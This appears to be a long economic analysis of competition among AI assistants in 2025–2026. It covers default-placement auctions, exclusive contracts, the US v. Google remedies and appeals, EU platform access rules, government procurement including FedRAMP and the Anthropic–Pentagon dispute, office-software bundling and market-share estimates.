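The incumbent would lose $20 a user if the newcomer got in, so it will pay up to $20 to keep the newcomer out. The newcomer would earn $10 if it got in and nothing otherwise, so it will pay at most $10. The incumbent therefore wins by paying slightly more than $10, even if the two assistants are equally good. It can pay more because it is protecting a monopoly, while the newcomer is bidding for half of a competitive market.

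Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published the same argument about patents in 1982. In general, the newcomer wins only if the two companies would earn more in total as competitors than the incumbent would earn alone. In the example, they would earn $20 in total, less than the incumbent's $30.

A better product can reverse the result. If the newcomer's assistant would earn $25 a user while the incumbent still earned $10, the newcomer could bid up to $25 and the incumbent only $20. But if the better assistant took so much of the incumbent's business that the incumbent earned only $3, the incumbent would bid up to $27 and win again. A newcomer therefore has a better chance when its product brings in new spending, as coding agents did, than when it does the incumbent's job slightly better.

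Google has no monopoly in assistants. During the remedies hearing OpenAI reported a share of about 85 per cent for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). But every question that someone puts to ChatGPT may be one fewer Google search, so Google has a reason to outbid OpenAI for a phone's button even if Gemini earns nothing there. It also has the money. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *US v. Google Amicus Brief* summarises a brief in which eight economists, lawyers and technologists told the appeals court that monopoly profits let Google outbid any rival, including AI companies.

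The example exaggerates what a phone maker can sell, since phone owners can install another assistant. If four in five users would choose their own assistant, the contract affects only the remaining one in five. The right is then worth an average of $4 per user to the incumbent and $2 to the newcomer. The incumbent still wins the auction, but the newcomer can compete for the other four in five users.

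### Why a phone maker would agree to exclude a rival

Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago long doubted that exclusive contracts could harm competition, but two later models revealed gaps in their reasoning. They argued that a phone maker that would suffer from having only one supplier would demand compensation for signing, and that this would cost the supplier more than a monopoly was worth. They concluded that an exclusive contract both sides accept must have some other benefit.

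Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton (1987) showed in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry* that a buyer and an incumbent can sign a contract at the expense of a newcomer who isn't party to it. Suppose a phone maker values an assistant at $100 a user, and the incumbent can supply it for $50. A potential newcomer's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100. Without a contract, a newcomer that costs less than $50 enters and sells at just under $50. Otherwise the phone maker pays the incumbent $100. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the phone maker expects to pay about $75 a user.

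The incumbent then offers a contract at $75, with a penalty of $50 if the phone maker buys elsewhere. The phone maker expects to pay $75 with or without the contract, so it has no reason to refuse. But a newcomer now has to charge $25 or less to make up for the penalty, and the chance that one can afford to enter falls from a half to a quarter. The incumbent's expected profit rises from $25 to $31.25, because it either sells at $75 or collects the penalty. Newcomers with costs between $25 and $50 stay out, although they could supply the phone maker more cheaply than the incumbent.

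A contract can penalize a phone maker for trying a rival AI assistant without including an explicit penalty. For example, if Google paid for search only while all the maker's phones had Gemini as the default assistant, the maker would lose the search payments on all its phones if it made ChatGPT the default on even one model.

*Naked Exclusion* (Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley, 1991) shows how an incumbent can use exclusive contracts to keep out a newcomer that needs scale. Suppose there are three phone makers, and the newcomer must sell to at least two of them to recover its fixed costs. Competition would be worth $9 to each phone maker, and monopoly is worth $7 per phone maker to the incumbent. Compensating all three would cost the incumbent $27, more than the $21 it would gain. But it has to sign only two, which costs $18. The newcomer then gives up, and the third phone maker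 faces a monopolist without being compensated. The incumbent may pay less than $18 if each phone maker expects the others to sign, since the newcomer would stay out even if one refused. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston worked out in 2000 when the argument holds, and buyers who can coordinate can prevent the exclusion.

Phone contracts alone could hardly keep OpenAI below the scale it needs, because it built its audience through an app and a website. They could more plausibly hold back an assistant that has to be part of the phone, such as one that answers to its name or acts inside other apps, because few phone owners can add that themselves.

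Exclusive contracts can also have benefits. A supplier has more reason to adapt its model to a phone if its place on that phone is secure. For most people, one assistant that works immediately is simpler than a choice of five. Competition between phone makers may lead them to pass on some of the payments they receive as lower prices. Suppliers may also compete harder for a contract if it is exclusive.

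Google made several such arguments at the search trial, and Judge Mehta rejected them on the evidence. According to the US Department of Justice, he found that exclusivity was not needed for browsers to work out of the box or for phones to be secure. He also found no evidence that competition for the default had led search engines to improve. The arguments are stronger for a supply contract, because each model that Apple adds beneath Siri must be adapted and tested separately.

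### What Google may no longer put in a contract

Judge Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, and an opinion of 5 December from the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) settled the final wording. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for defaults. But Google must change its contracts, and the new rules cover Gemini as well as search.

Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*, reprints the judge's list of banned terms. Google may not make access to its app store, or any other Google app, depend on where a phone maker puts Gemini. It may not make payment for one of its products conditional on the placement of another, or stop a partner from distributing other companies' assistants. Contracts that pay for placement must end within a year. Google can't renew them automatically, and partners may choose differently for each device and access point, according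 to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The rules would have freed Motorola to make Perplexity its default.

They probably do not limit the Siri agreement to a year, because they apply where Google's payment depends on the placement of a Google product. Under the Siri agreement, Apple pays Google, and Siri AI carries Apple's name. If so, Google can now sign a multi-year supply contract more easily than a multi-year placement contract.

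AI companies can also benefit from the judgment because it requires Google to help competitors. An assistant developer qualifies if it meets security standards and plans to offer a search engine or a product that competes with search engines. Google must give it a one-time copy of certain data from the search index, and regular data on how users behave. For five years Google must also sell it search results, for no more than 40 per cent of its queries in the first year and a falling share after that. This would spare a newcomer some of the work of building its own index. Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026 for six years, but PPC Land reports that the judge described the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies qualify as far from settled.

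### What a yearly auction changes

Under the ban on exclusivity, Google can still pay for its assistant to be the default but not for it to be the only one, so the $30 from the monopoly example no longer applies. Suppose each company now earns $14 a user when its assistant is the default and $8 when users have to open it themselves. The default is then worth $6 a user to either company, and two equally good assistants have an equal chance of getting it.

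Google's search business upsets this balance. If having Gemini as the default also saves Google $5 a user in search revenue, Google will pay up to $11 a user. It would then win every year by bidding just over $6, so holding the auction more often does not by itself let a newcomer in.

The one-year limit helps newcomers considerably because the best version of an AI assistant is usually less than a year old. Suppose the newcomer's assistant improves during the year until the default is worth $12 to it. It then wins the next auction for just over $11. Under a three-year contract, it would have had to wait two more years, and users might have settled on Gemini by then.

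The company that holds the default also has an advantage in each auction. Some of its users will stay from habit, as many people did in the Bing experiment after the payments stopped, and a phone maker will worry about losing revenue if it switches. A newcomer might hesitate to spend a lot on integration for a default position it could lose after twelve months. But the twelve-month limit applies only to Google, so OpenAI or Perplexity can sign for three years and ask for exclusivity, as long as they do not break competition law.

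Judge Mehta thought that AI companies were better able to bid for distribution than rival search engines had been. The largest certainly are, since Anthropic raised $91.6 billion in its share offering, more than three times what Google paid for all its search placements in 2021. But Anthropic has promised far more than that to its computing suppliers, and money it spends on placements cannot go towards chips. Mehta expressed only a "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors for distribution", and said he was ready to reconsider a ban on payments if competition did not recover.

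### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. Google wants the whole judgment overturned. It argues that its browser contracts were not exclusive and that under the judge's test, which it calls wrong, any monopolist would break the law by making the best offer. According to its brief, 28 per cent of American queries come through Safari and Firefox, 19 per cent through Android devices, and slightly more than half through channels that nobody has challenged. Google says the Android contracts are too small to support the ruling alone, so it would win the case if it won on browsers. The government replies that the ruling should stand even then.

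Google argues that the duty to share data with AI companies is unjustified, because assistants like ChatGPT did not exist when it signed the contracts at issue and it never had a monopoly over such assistants. The government points out that Google itself had proposed applying the contract rules to AI products. If Google won only a narrow ruling on remedies, newcomers might therefore lose their right to its data, while phone makers would remain free to carry their assistants. If the appeals court overturned the finding of monopoly, all the remedies would end, including the contract rules.

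In its own appeal, the government says the judge should have asked first whether competition could recover without a ban on payments, and considered the harm to phone makers only if he had several effective remedies to choose from. He had declined the ban because phone and browser makers might lose so much revenue that their own products would suffer, though he could not predict this with certainty. He also cited a study that found a large loss to consumers, most of whom prefer Google. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that without a ban Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

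In the bidding example, a ban removes Google's bid, so the newcomer gets the default for whatever the next bidder would pay. Users who prefer Google have to change the setting, and phone makers lose most of their income from the default. The economists' brief to the appeals court proposes a compromise called Pay for Half, under which Google could pay for the default on at most half of the devices in each of a partner's product lines. The phone maker would keep much of Google's money, and rivals could bid for the other half without competing against Google. The compromise would also show how well a newcomer does as the default, which no experiment on phones has yet measured. The drawback is that two people who bought the same phone could find different assistants on it.

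Apple, Samsung, Motorola, Mozilla, Microsoft and OpenAI all filed their own briefs. On 5 October 2026, Google repeated its argument that competition on the merits never breaks the law (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). Both sides asked the court to hear them as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but by late October it had not set a date. In the trial court, Google is also arguing that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the remedies order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

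### xAI's case against Apple and OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas over the agreement that put ChatGPT into Siri. OpenAI, the company accused of benefiting from a default, was itself a newcomer. xAI claimed that the agreement denied its assistant Grok data from billions of iPhone users, that Apple had turned down its request for a similar integration, and that Apple ranked rival chatbots unfairly in its App Store. According to MacRumors' *Apple and OpenAI Must Face xAI Lawsuit Over Siri Integration* (2025), Apple and OpenAI answered that no exclusivity agreement stopped Apple from adding other chatbots to Siri.

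Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss X Corp's lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI in November 2025. He said his order was not a judgment on the merits and that he would look at the disputed facts later, according to CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*. 9to5Mac quotes his view that summary judgment, a ruling on the written evidence without a trial, would suit the issues better.

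The case seems hard for xAI to win. If the agreement was not exclusive, xAI's complaint comes down to Apple refusing to deal with it, and American courts rarely force a company to deal with a rival. Apple's choice of Gemini two months later also suggests that OpenAI had not shut rivals out of Siri. xAI can answer that Judge Mehta found Google's search contracts exclusive in practice, although they also had no express ban on rivals. But he relied on evidence that the contracts covered about half of all search queries, and xAI would have difficulty showing anything similar for ChatGPT in Siri, because most people use ChatGPT through its own app.

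### Access to Android in Europe

European regulators can order access to phone features without first proving that a contract harmed competition. The Digital Markets Act requires Google, which owns Android, to let other companies use the same phone features as its own services, free of charge. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants. The same day, it opened a second set of proceedings on Google's duty to share search data, including whether chatbot companies may have it.

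An Android user can already choose ChatGPT or Perplexity as the default assistant in the phone's settings. But Gemini can do things that these assistants can't, such as waking reliably to a spoken phrase while the screen is off or carrying out tasks across other apps. An assistant without these abilities is a worse product however good its model is, and a newcomer cannot buy them at any price if the owner of the operating system keeps them for itself. Google's ownership of Android may therefore protect Gemini better than any payment to Samsung.

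Google replied that Android is already open, and that more rules could weaken users' privacy and security. The concern is serious because an assistant that can read the screen and send messages could do a lot of damage. This is a reason to test assistants before giving them such powers, provided Gemini has to pass the same tests.

Access rules can also lead device makers to withhold features. Apple held back several from the European Union in 2024, blaming the act's requirements, and Siri AI is missing there too. European iPhone owners therefore have a weaker built-in assistant, which makes it easier for ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral to compete.

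### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

People in much of Europe and Latin America already spend their time on the messaging app WhatsApp, so a newcomer could reach them there without persuading them to install anything. Companies did this through Meta's system for exchanging messages between businesses and customers. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to ban general-purpose chatbots from 15 January 2026. Businesses could still use AI to answer their own customers, and Meta's assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained a system it had not designed for them, and that the companies that make them could reach people through app stores and websites.

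Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the ban while it investigated. Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January 2026. In February the European Commission told Meta that the company had probably broken the rules on abuse of dominance, and that the Commission intended to order it to restore access in the meantime. Meta responded in March by offering to restore rival chatbots' access in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

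The reported fee was between 5 and 13 euro cents a message, depending on the country. At ten answers a day, a newcomer would pay €180 to €475 a year for each user, while the computing for those answers costs between 40 cents and $2.40. No free assistant could cover that, and a $20 monthly subscription would barely cover the low end, so the fee would keep newcomers off WhatsApp almost as effectively as the ban did.

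The ban did little harm to OpenAI, because it could direct its users to its own app. It was much worse for small companies like Luzia, a Spanish start-up that began as a WhatsApp chatbot and built its audience there. Luzia had no contract with a phone maker and had not needed one. A change in another company's terms of service then took away its main route to users, with three months' notice.

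## What do contracts with governments and large companies decide?

A government agency or a large company chooses an assistant for thousands of employees at once. It may spend months on security checks first, and it usually already pays Microsoft, Google or Amazon for other software.

### How a US agency buys an assistant

Before a US federal agency uses an assistant that runs on the supplier's servers, the service normally needs authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets security rules for cloud services. Under the older process, the supplier finds an agency willing to sponsor it, then documents how it meets about 160 security requirements for the least sensitive data, 320 for most ordinary agency data or 410 for the most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor tests the service, the agency decides whether to accept the remaining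 risk, and FedRAMP staff review the file. Other agencies can reuse the results, but each must sign its own approval.

Getting FedRAMP authorisation to sell cloud services to US federal agencies commonly took a year or more. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that reported costs ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Even $3 million would be only a five-hundredth of the cost of a leading training run, so the delay matters more than the money. Companies also need a sponsor, which favours those that agencies already know.

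The Pentagon has its own scale for cloud security. Level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information, Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified as secret.

A newcomer can avoid much of this authorisation work by selling through a cloud that is already authorised. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), agencies can use Claude at FedRAMP's high level through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Amazon's government cloud offers some Claude models at the Pentagon's Levels 4 and 5. The drawback is that Amazon and Google also sell their own models to the same agencies.

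The leading newcomers now have authorised products too. OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). This suggests that a company does not have to start the authorisation process again for each new model.

FedRAMP announced a faster process, called 20x, in March 2025. Under 20x, companies show that they are secure through measured results instead of long written descriptions. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reports that FedRAMP finalised the rules in June 2026. The rules replaced the old levels with classes, from a new entry-level Class A up to Class D for the most sensitive unclassified data.

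| Level | Assistants in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Class B (formerly low) | Gemini for Government, in a pilot |
| Class C (formerly moderate) | Perplexity; ChatGPT, in a pilot; Claude Enterprise, in process |
| Class D (formerly high) | none yet, but Claude for Government has the old high level |
| Pentagon Levels 4 and 5 | some Claude models, through Amazon |

The reform was slow, with more than 17 months between its announcement and the first Class A certificate (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). But the first company to earn a Class C certificate under the final rules was Perplexity, which is much smaller than Google. The Department of Agriculture and the GSA, the agency that negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, can now use Perplexity. Nearly 100 other products have started the certification process.

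Faster approval helps newcomers only if agencies trust it. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) points out that the companies pay the assessors who test them, and that the small FedRAMP office was an early target of the Trump administration's cost-cutting. If agencies stop trusting the approvals, they may fall back on suppliers they already use.

### A dollar per agency

In August 2025 the GSA began announcing deals that gave agencies AI assistants for almost nothing. The table shows what happened when the first offers expired.

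| Assistant | First price | Next price |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency for a year | half price per token, until the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40 per cent off, from October 2026 |
| Gemini | 47 cents per agency | the same, until 28 February 2027 |

Reports differ on what the $1 price for Claude covered. The GSA's first deals were usually priced per agency, but *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user.

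At 47 cents per agency, Gemini would bring Google $188 from 400 agencies. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the deal also takes 20 per cent off Google's cloud services and builds on an earlier 71 per cent discount on Workspace, its office software. Google can therefore earn money from these other products even when an agency pays almost nothing for Gemini.

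A newcomer could afford to match the incumbents' price as long as government employees only chatted. OpenAI said more than a million of them had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements. Serving a chat user costs 40 cents to $2.40 a year, so serving a million would cost at most $2.4 million a year. If they all ran agents that used 100 times the tokens, serving them would cost $40 million to $240 million. xAI matched the incumbents by offering Grok to agencies for 42 cents.

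OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, probably because use is growing. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies make no spending commitment. OpenAI is waiving its fee of $15 per user per month, which would come to $180 million a year for a million users. State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms, which extends the offer to about 23 million people.

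The GSA says its deals have saved $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or $400 each. It presumably measures the savings against list prices, which few agencies would have paid for every employee.

Dudley warns that free offers to governments have led to later costs. After the cyberattacks of the early 2020s, Microsoft gave agencies free security upgrades, and agencies that came to rely on them then had a reason to pay to keep them. The new AI contracts bind agencies less, because they can stop using ChatGPT or Claude without owing anything more. The main cost of leaving would be retraining staff and rebuilding any software connected to the assistant.

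### What the Pentagon was worth to Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Google was the only incumbent of the four. The full $200 million would have been about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but it would have transformed a start-up with $20 million in sales.

Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The label restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon.

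The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

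Anthropic argued that the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's powers, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had good enough grounds to treat the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. An army has reason to worry about a supplier that might change or restrict a model in the middle of an operation, but the same worry could apply to incumbents such as Google and Microsoft, which can also change the models they supply.

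On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also says it never got the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

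In March Anthropic's executives told the court that the designation could cost billions of dollars in sales in 2026, partly by scaring off other customers. Revenue still grew, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. Nobody can know how much faster it would have grown without the dispute, but any loss was small compared with the gain. The GSA, a civilian agency, still signed its wider agreement with Anthropic seven months after the designation. Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local bodies now use Claude.

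The dispute also shows how quickly a government can change supplier. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. That took about three months. The Pentagon had an interest in making the change look easy, but even half that pace would be fast for a military buyer. The Pentagon also said it would no longer depend on a single AI company. In May it had announced agreements with several others, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to run AI on its classified networks.

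Governments can harm AI companies more as regulators than as customers. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Fable has since returned to the market. Roytburg cites media reports that Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable reveal software vulnerabilities and took their findings to the White House. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, and also sells competing models.

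According to some reports, Amazon told Anthropic first, and its warning may have been honest. Amazon's stake in Anthropic had produced more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, so it had a lot to lose. But an incumbent that tests, hosts and resells a newcomer's models is well placed to find their flaws and report them. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

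Civilian contracts now also raise the question of who decides how a model may be used. In March 2026 the GSA published a draft clause requiring suppliers to allow any lawful government use, the same demand that Anthropic had refused from the Pentagon. The GSA issued its clause for AI purchases at the end of September. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) found that some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

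### When a government prefers its own country's supplier

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the French AI company. The agreement gives the armed forces and several public bodies access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.

OpenAI or Google could meet a requirement for local storage by using servers in France, but neither can become a French company. A preference for domestic suppliers is therefore a barrier under Stigler's definition, because foreign companies face an obstacle that domestic ones do not. It disadvantages both American incumbents and American newcomers, and it helps French newcomers.

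The American order of 12 June strengthened the case for such preferences. A ministry in Paris that had built its work around Fable could have lost access to it overnight because of a decision in Washington. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries, though he said Europe had no real answer to the American models. France gains independence by using Mistral's models, but they are weaker than the best American ones.

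### Assistants that come with the office software

Most large companies already pay Microsoft or Google for email, documents and spreadsheets. In January 2025 Google added Gemini to its business plans and raised the price of the standard plan from $12 to $14 per user per month. Until then, Gemini had cost $20 extra.

Suppose a company would pay up to $30 a month per employee for a newcomer's assistant and up to $20 for its office supplier's. If the supplier sells its assistant separately for $15, the company gains $5 by buying it, so the newcomer can win the contract at any price below $25. If the supplier includes its assistant in a package that the company buys anyway, the newcomer can charge at most $10, the extra value its assistant offers. Serving an employee who uses an agent heavily costs between $4 and $20 a month, so the newcomer could lose money at that price.

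*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) shows that bundling can hurt a newcomer even if its product is just as good as the incumbent's and customers want only one of the two. Suppose the amounts customers would pay for an office suite are spread evenly between $0 and $100, as are the amounts they would pay for an assistant. The two amounts are unrelated, and neither product costs anything to supply. If the incumbent sells the products separately for $50 each, a newcomer can charge just under $50 for its assistant and sell to half of all customers, earning about $25 per potential customer.

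If the incumbent sells its assistant and office suite only as a pair for $100, the newcomer can sell its assistant only to people who do not value the office suite enough to buy the pair. At a price of p dollars, it sells to a share of customers equal to (1 − p/100)². Its best price is about $33, at which 44 per cent of customers buy and it earns $14.80 per potential customer. Bundling has cut its income by 41 per cent, even though the incumbent's total price has not fallen. Nearly all real companies need office software, so the newcomer's position is worse than in the model.

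Microsoft instead charged $30 per user per month, on top of the office subscription, for Copilot, its main assistant in Word, Excel and Outlook. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot users among more than 450 million commercial users of its office software, or about 3 per cent. Having the customer's contract was evidently not enough to sell an expensive addition. In May 2026 Microsoft began selling a $99 package that combines its most complete office plan with Copilot and tools for managing agents, which is closer to the bundle in the example.

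In a similar case, Slack, which makes a workplace messaging app, complained to the European Commission in 2020 that Microsoft was including its rival product Teams with Office. In September 2025, the Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to offer cheaper versions of Office without Teams. A start-up selling an assistant could run out of money long before such a case ended.

A newcomer can also sell its model to the company that owns the bundle. Microsoft has offered Claude inside Copilot since September 2025, alongside OpenAI's models. As with Gemini inside Siri, the supplier earns revenue but the incumbent keeps the contract with the customer.

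### Buying through the cloud company

Large companies often promise to spend a set amount with a cloud provider over several years in return for a discount, and they owe the full amount even if they use less. Purchases of other firms' software through the provider's marketplace can count towards this amount. Amazon generally lets them cover up to a quarter of it.

Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million with Amazon this year and expects to use only $9 million. If it buys a $1 million assistant through Amazon's marketplace, it pays nothing extra, because it would have owed that million anyway. If it bought the same assistant directly, it would pay $11 million in all. A newcomer that is not in the marketplace would have to give its assistant away to match the offer.

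A newcomer can usually join the marketplace, though, for a fee of a few per cent of sales. It also avoids much of the work of becoming an approved supplier, because the customer already has a contract with Amazon and receives one bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Prepaid cloud spending has probably helped Anthropic more than it has hindered it.

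Selling models through a cloud provider's marketplace is risky for AI developers because the provider can see which customers buy which models, change its fees and list its own models first. It has less reason to use this power against a developer whose models earn it money from sales and computing, but a small newcomer brings in less of both.

### How firmly customers are tied

Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many of their contracts let them cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic has committed to paying for years of computing capacity.

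Customers who can leave easily are easier for a new rival to win. Anthropic has begun offering lower prices to customers who sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A customer that moves its work to a rival before using up the minimum pays the rival and still owes Anthropic the rest, which has the same effect as the penalty in Aghion and Bolton's model. In June 2026 Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, or about twelve weeks of sales at its second-quarter pace, so these contracts do not yet close off much of the market.

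Some customers are wary of multi-year contracts. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the software company Fireblocks, told Axios that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space" because any rival might produce the next great thing.

Payment records also suggest that companies change AI suppliers quickly. Ramp handles card and invoice payments for American businesses. In April 2026, more of its customers paid Anthropic than OpenAI for the first time, about 34 per cent against 32 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp's customers lean towards young technology companies, which change suppliers more readily than a bank or a hospital would. Its data also miss Gemini when it comes with Google's office software, and Claude when a company buys it through Amazon, so they are weak evidence of how well bundles work.

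Despite its lead, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to the products. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and had concerns about how long Anthropic kept data from Fable, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that business use dips in the summer. A company with accounts at both suppliers can move work between them without cancelling either account, so a change like this may affect usage long before it affects the number of customers.

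## How have new assistants fared against the incumbents?

Newcomers made two of the three most popular AI assistants in 2026. At the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the users of assistant apps, Google's Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude had 10.3 per cent. No other assistant reached 5 per cent. These estimates come from the research company Sensor Tower, and 林 (2026) reported them in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*.

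The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives Sensor Tower's figures for the same month: about 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. These figures match the shares if all assistants together had about 2.4 billion monthly users, counting each person once for every assistant they use. At that total, every assistant with a share below 5 per cent had fewer than about 120 million monthly users.

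Sensor Tower applies one method to every app, but companies count their own users in different ways. OpenAI counts weekly users, and its head of consumer products said on 2 November 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Google and Meta count monthly users, which gives a higher number for the same pattern of use. Google's own figure for Gemini in May was 900 million, more than a third above Sensor Tower's estimate.

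Meta also launched a personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That figure does not show how many people use Muse regularly.

| Assistant | Launched | Monthly users | Other measure | Own data centres | Default or built-in placement |
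|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 1.1 billion (Sensor Tower, May 2026) | 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, November 2026) | almost none | no, but an optional extra in Siri from 2024 |
| Gemini | 2023 | more than 1 billion (Google, October 2026) | – | yes | yes, in Android and Chrome |
| Meta AI and Muse | 2023 and 2026 | Meta AI: 1 billion (Meta, May 2025) | Muse: 10 million accounts set up (Meta, October 2026) | yes | Meta AI: yes, in WhatsApp and Instagram; Muse: no |
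| Copilot | 2023 | under 120 million (Sensor Tower, May 2026) | 15 million paid users (Microsoft, January 2026) | yes | yes, in Windows and Office |
| Claude | 2023 | 245 million (Sensor Tower, May 2026) | $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Anthropic) | almost none | no |
| Grok | 2023 | 117 million (SpaceX, March 2026) | – | yes | yes, in the social network X |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | under 120 million (Sensor Tower, May 2026) | 168 billion tokens written in a day (DeepSeek, February 2025) | a small fleet | no |
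| Perplexity | 2022 | under 120 million (Sensor Tower, May 2026) | – | no | on Samsung's Galaxy S26, beside Gemini |
| Instinct | 2026 | not known | – | no | no |

Sensor Tower probably misses much of DeepSeek's use in China, where Google's app store does not operate.

### Do data centres and placement decide?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the firms that own cloud infrastructure are best placed to win the AI race. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure determines whether oligopolists or entrepreneurs build future applications.

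Owning infrastructure has not made Microsoft a leader in AI assistants. Analysts estimate that it bought about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre chips, but its assistant, Copilot, has far fewer users than ChatGPT. Copilot is better placed, because Microsoft put it into Windows and Office. It has also run on OpenAI's models since its launch in 2023, so its answers are much the same as ChatGPT's. People probably chose ChatGPT because they knew it first or preferred the app.

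Microsoft did not build a leading model of its own, but a lack of chips was not the reason. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, has said that the contract with OpenAI kept Microsoft from training the largest models until October 2025. Microsoft also had less need to outdo OpenAI because it earned money from renting it computing capacity and owning a stake in it.

Apple had the best placement, since Siri has come with every iPhone since 2011. But Siri could not answer the questions that people took to ChatGPT, and Apple eventually based the new version on Google's models. Siegler (2026), a technology columnist, judges in *The AI Assistant Wars* that Siri AI is better than the old Siri but not as good as Muse or Dots, the personal agent that OpenAI builds into ChatGPT. He still considers its presence on almost every Apple device a big advantage.

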